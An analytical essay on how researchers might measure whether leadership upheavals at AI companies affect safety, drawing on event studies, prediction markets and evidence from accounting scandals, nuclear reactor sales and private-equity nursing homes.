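Suppose a company had published how many safety staff left in each of the 19 months before an upheaval, and an observer decided in advance to look only at the month after it. If departures had shown no trend, there is a one in 20 chance that more people would leave in that month than in any of the 19 by luck. An observer who checks four unrelated indicators this way has about a 19% chance that at least one will stand out by luck (1 − 0.95⁴), so the report should include all four results. The test also requires a dated event, which can be hard to establish. OpenAI denies that it broke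 up its Preparedness team at all, so critics would first have to agree with the company on what happened and when.

The short window of a share-price study is the hardest part to copy. A share price can react within minutes to profits that are years away, but a new board may take a year to change how a company tests its models, and by then other things will have changed too. Measuring how long the company tested its first two major releases after an upheaval might be a reasonable compromise, provided those models weren't nearly finished when it happened.

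### Could forecasts of risk replace prices?

A prediction market on AI risk would react as quickly as a share price and bear more directly on safety. If the price of a market on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2035 normally moved by 0.2 percentage points a day, a jump from 5% to 7% within an hour of Altman's dismissal would be good evidence that traders thought the dismissal had made AI more dangerous. Vollmer's Manifold question couldn't provide this evidence because he posted it after the dismissal, so there was no earlier price for comparison.

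If the catastrophe such a market covers is human extinction, nobody will be left to collect the winnings. Even someone who puts the chance at 10% then has no financial reason to buy at any price, so the price could stay near zero however worried traders were.

Contracts on smaller catastrophes can pay out, but the wait discourages traders from correcting a wrong price. Suppose in December 2026 the price is 7% and a trader is certain that the catastrophe won't happen. Betting against it costs 93 cents and pays a dollar after nine years, or about 0.8% a year. A savings account would probably pay more, so the price can stay too high. Few people would trade in such a market, and a company that knew regulators were watching the price could push it down cheaply.

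Bond markets are much larger than the market for one company's shares and harder to manipulate, and they reflect beliefs about the whole economy instead of that company's profits. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compared bond yields around the releases of open and closed AI models. But yields also respond to inflation, growth and government borrowing, and with so many bonds and days to check, some results will look significant by chance. For corporate bonds maturing in seven to ten years, the study found a statistically significant gap between open and closed models 13 days before release, which can't have been a reaction to the models unless the plans had leaked.

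A more promising arrangement might be to pay a fixed panel of forecasters to answer the same questions every month, starting before any upheaval. For example, they could estimate the chance that outsiders will confirm a break-in by one of OpenAI's models within the next year. Their usual monthly changes would show whether a jump after an upheaval was unusual. Since each question is settled within a year, anyone could check whether events the panel rated at 20% happened about 20% of the time. The panel would still be reporting beliefs, and good judgement about break-ins may not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

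## Upheavals in other industries and their safety records

In some industries, researchers can count the accidents or deaths that follow an upheaval instead of relying on estimates of risk. Companies outside AI have also been through far more upheavals, so a study can compare hundreds of cases. A lot of this research is about accounting scandals, but most of that work examines who leaves the company rather than whether it behaves better afterwards.

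### Who leaves after an accounting scandal

Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff (1999), in *Management Turnover and Governance Changes following the Revelation of Fraud*, found little systematic evidence that companies suspected of fraud or charged with it had unusually high turnover among senior managers or directors. A simple comparison suggested somewhat higher turnover at these companies, but the difference disappeared once the study controlled for other company characteristics. A company caught misstating its accounts does have several reasons to change its leaders, since new directors may watch managers more closely or lend the company their good reputations and political connections.

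Later studies found much higher turnover among leaders of companies that corrected their published accounts. *A Changing of the Guard* (Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues, 2006) covers companies that had filed a material restatement, meaning a correction large enough to matter to investors. Their chief executives and finance chiefs were more than twice as likely to leave as those at similar companies, and their directors were about 70% more likely to leave. *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* (Desai, Hogan and Wilkins) covers restatements announced in 1997 or 1998. At least one top manager left within two years at 60% of the restating companies, compared with 35% of companies of similar age, size and industry.

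*Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms* (Beneish, Marshall and Yang, 2016) lists estimates of how many chief executives lose their jobs after a misstatement, which range from 29% to 88%. The studies probably disagree largely because they counted different people. The lowest figure is for founders, many of them at companies that had recently listed their shares, and the highest is for chief executives whom regulators had named in court filings. Departures also varied with the kind of misstatement, as about 8% of chief executives left after innocent errors and 49% after irregularities.

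Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, got an even higher figure by tracing all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 cases. Of these, 93% had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement period. Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, included companies that were only under suspicion, and managers and directors who may have had nothing to do with the fraud.

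A longer period also includes more departures, whether or not there was a scandal. If 15% of chief executives leave every year for ordinary reasons, 56% will leave within five years (1 − 0.85⁵). A high departure rate after a scandal therefore means little without a comparison group.

The timing of the scandals may explain some of the disagreement, but the stricter American accounting law of 2002 can't explain the results of Arthaud-Day and colleagues. According to Beneish and colleagues, the restatements in that study date from 1998 and 1999, and the turnover figures cover the following two years.

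Studies can also disagree because of their statistical controls. Suppose a study of whether managers lose their jobs because of fraud controls for profits. If the companies that committed fraud were already doing badly, their managers might have lost their jobs anyway, and the control rightly removes a false effect. But if news of the fraud reduced profits, the same control removes part of the real effect.

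### Whether new leaders fix the fault

A company can change its board without anyone leaving by adding directors. American companies accused of fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001 increased the share of outside directors on their boards and on the committees that monitor management. Their later share prices and operating results were about the same as those of similar companies that had not been accused. The new directors may have helped, but the companies might have recovered without them. Healthy profits also don't show that the companies had begun reporting their accounts honestly.

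A better test is whether the fault comes back. In *Can Management Turnover Restore the Financial Statement Credibility of Restating Firms?*, Dao, Huang and colleagues (2014) examined 1,485 yearly records of companies that restated their accounts in 2004 or 2005. Companies that replaced their chief executive or finance chief were more likely to restate again than those that kept them, and most of the later restatements were attributable to the new managers. Dao and colleagues suggest that the upheaval distracted people from fixing the accounts and that the new managers were under pressure to show good results.

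The study doesn't prove that replacing managers made matters worse. The companies with the worst problems were probably the most likely to replace their managers, and they might have misstated their accounts again whoever was in charge. Regulators may also have watched these companies more closely, since their later restatements more often resulted from an official investigation. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that changing leaders fixes the problem.

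A change of leaders is better evidence that something went wrong. In Desai and colleagues' figures, a restating company is 1.7 times as likely to lose a top manager as a similar company (60% versus 35%). That is a fairly weak signal, because top managers often leave companies that haven't restated anything.

Altman's survival is also less unusual than it may seem. Beneish and colleagues studied 427 chief executives after intentional misreporting at their companies and found that 244 (57%) kept their jobs. Boards were more likely to keep founders, perhaps because founders know things a successor would take years to learn, or because they have too much power over the directors. Both explanations could apply to Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, so his return does little to show which is right.

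Some founders who "resigned" after misreporting stayed on as chair or in another leading position. A board that announces a resignation may therefore have changed less than a board that keeps its chief executive but stops letting him choose what the directors see. Beneish and colleagues also found that outside directors were about 15% more likely to keep the chief executive if they had been selling unusual amounts of the company's shares at the same time as he had. They take this as a sign of trust between the directors and the chief executive, which a check of the directors' formal independence would have missed.

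### Reactors that changed owners

Restatements measure honesty in accounting, not physical safety. A study of American nuclear power is a closer model for judging an AI upheaval, because control of many reactors changed and the researcher could count unsafe events before and after.

Until the late 1990s, most American reactors belonged to utilities whose prices regulators set to cover their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, report that utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, which sold their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

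Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that stayed with utilities, using difference-in-differences. Four measures stood in for safety:

- initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- the regulator's more serious enforcement actions
- workers' exposure to radiation

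The comparison group was essential because the whole industry was improving. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, counted the reports of adverse events that operators must send to the regulator. Operators filed about five a month for a typical reactor in the mid-1980s but about one every three months after 2001, and the sharpest fall came around the turn of the millennium. The median sale took place in 2001. Most of the improvement since the 1980s that a new owner could have pointed to had happened before the sale, and it had happened at other companies' reactors too.

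Hausman found that safety improved on all four measures at the sold reactors relative to the others. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, which gave them more chances for something to go wrong. But Hausman calls the estimates noisy, because unsafe events are rare even across this many reactors.

The fewer unsafe events there are, the larger a fall in their rate must be to be statistically significant. Suppose 50 reactors are sold and 50 are not, each has one unsafe event every two years, and there are ten years of data before the sales and ten after. Each group then has 250 events in each period. If the events are independent, the standard error of the relative change on a log scale is √(4 ÷ 250), or about 0.13. The sold reactors' rate would have to fall by about 22% relative to the others to pass the usual test of significance. With one AI company, one competitor and ten incidents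 at each in each period, the fall would have to be about 71%.

Hausman attributes the improvement to the large amount of money an independent producer loses when its reactor stops. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day of operation was very profitable, and owners had a strong reason to prevent malfunctions that could shut it down. Utilities had less reason to worry about shutdowns because their regulated prices covered their costs.

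This reasoning depends on the regulator being able to close an unsafe plant. Hausman also warns that owners have too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. Nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the study assumes that reactors with fewer small events are also less likely to have a catastrophe.

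### How firm the nuclear result is

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the effect on initiating events and found it much smaller and less significant after they corrected several problems with the data and methods. It was consistently insignificant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, a two-page reply in the same journal.

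A result that depends on two years of data is worrying, especially when those years came well after most of the sales. Something unrelated may have happened to the reactors in those years. Or better maintenance may take years to prevent a malfunction, in which case stopping the data in 2007 would hide a real effect. Leaving out data also makes any effect harder to detect.

The reanalysis weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer, but even an insignificant improvement is some evidence against the policymakers' fear that safety would get much worse. Five years after the original study, researchers disagreed about the size of the effect, even with about 100 reactors and official records.

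Initiating events do have an important advantage over most incident counts because operators can hardly hide them. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, point out that an automatic shutdown shows up in a plant's electricity output. Managers can miss other safety events or decide not to report them.

Bizet and colleagues used this difference to study French local commissions, which monitor nuclear plants and inform the public about them. The commissions' budgets ranged from about €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year. A commission might get more money because people already consider its plant dangerous, so the researchers relied on budget changes linked to errors in the local government's revenue forecasts, which should have nothing to do with the plant. They looked separately at automatic shutdowns, the plants' reliability and the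 events managers could have hidden. More monitoring made managers report more of what they were supposed to, but did not make them noticeably more careful. An extra €2,000 a year raised compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%.

The assessors now embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise make the companies more open without making them more careful. It would help to track a kind of AI incident that is as hard to hide as a reactor shutdown, but break-ins at other organisations don't qualify, because the victims may not notice them.

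### Nursing homes that private equity bought

Another kind of takeover, the purchase of American nursing homes by private equity firms, seems to have caused patient deaths. These firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to make them more profitable within a few years. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674 in 128 deals. The researchers followed 4.2 million short-stay patients insured by Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people, and counted deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

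They first compared each home with itself before and after its purchase, relative to other homes. The death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the average rate. But the homes began taking healthier patients after the purchases, so this comparison probably understates the harm.

To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients' residences and nursing homes. Patients strongly prefer a nearby nursing home, and the median distance was only 4.8 miles. People who live near a home owned by private equity are therefore more likely to go there, for reasons that have little to do with their health. With this method, the estimated effect of going to such a home was an 11% increase in the death rate relative to the average. The two sets of figures imply that roughly 15% of patients died within the period, so the larger estimate is about 16 additional deaths per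 1,000 patients and the smaller is three.

Other findings make the result more believable. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' official quality ratings fell. The homes had not been getting worse before the purchases. The effect also appeared at large chains whose size hadn't changed, so it wasn't just a result of small homes joining bigger companies.

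The main remaining doubt comes from the fact that investors choose which homes to buy, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully correct for this. They also found that a few patients benefited slightly. In earlier research, Huang and Bowblis used a similar distance method for five chains in Ohio and found little evidence of worse quality, though they did not look at deaths.

Nuclear operators and nursing homes both came under owners with stronger reasons to make a profit, but the results differed because poor performance threatens a reactor's income more than a nursing home's. A malfunction at a reactor stops the owner's income, and the regulator can keep the plant closed. A nursing home can lose staff without losing many patients, because frail people find quality hard to judge and tend to choose the closest home. Governments also pay about three quarters of the average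 home's revenue. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly at homes that got an above-median share of their revenue from Medicare.

Neither result therefore applies to AI companies in general. If investors gain power over an AI company, the nuclear case is a reason to expect fewer failures that interrupt its service, but the nursing home case is a reason to worry about harms its customers can't see.

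### What these studies had that AI lacks

The reactor and nursing-home studies had four advantages over any study of OpenAI's crisis:

| | Reactors | Nursing homes | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units to compare | 103 reactors, almost half of them sold | About 12,400 homes, 1,674 of them bought | A handful of companies |
| Source of reports | Mandatory reports to a regulator | Medicare's patient records | Mostly what companies choose to disclose |
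| Unsafe event | Standard reporting criteria since 1984 | Death during the stay or within 90 days | No common definition |
| Data from before the change | About 17 years of standardised reports before the median sale | Several years for most purchases | Very little before November 2023 |

New York's 72-hour rule, which takes effect in January 2027, could provide mandatory reports of critical incidents. Its wording could also provide part of a common definition, because it will apply to every company the law covers. Companies may still interpret the wording differently, as American reactor operators could before 1984, while each reactor's own licence still determined what it had to report. Outside researchers would also need access to the reports, or at least to a count for each company.

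A reporting law cannot recover data from the years before it took effect, and Benson's study shows how much this weakens the evidence. In the 1970s, Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, with a new regulator, and licensing became much slower and stricter. Benson wanted to know whether this made reactors safer, but standardised reports began only in 1984, after most of the change, so the study compares reactors whose licensing had taken different lengths of time.

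Reactors that had longer reviews before they were allowed to operate filed fewer reports afterward. Each additional 1% of review time was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports, so the roughly fourfold increase in review times during this period would correspond to 42% fewer. But Benson doesn't claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement, and other signs of scrutiny, such as how many documents a state government had submitted, showed no relationship with safety. A researcher studying November 2023 also lacks earlier data and has far fewer cases. A researcher studying an upheaval in 2029 might have two years of earlier reports.

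A law cannot increase the number of frontier companies. A researcher could count models or training runs instead, but those at one company share the same management, so they are not independent cases. When studying licensing, Benson treated tens of thousands of monthly counts as only 115 independent cases, because each reactor had been licensed once.

The reports would be more useful if they covered small events as well as critical ones. American reactor operators must report a safety system that failed to work as intended or a breach of the plant's technical rules, even if nobody was hurt. The AI equivalents might include a test environment with an open internet connection, a monitoring system that stopped working, or a model released before a required review. Such failures happen more often than disasters, so researchers could more easily detect a change in their number. They would still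 have to assume, as Hausman did, that a company with fewer small failures is less likely to have a catastrophic one.
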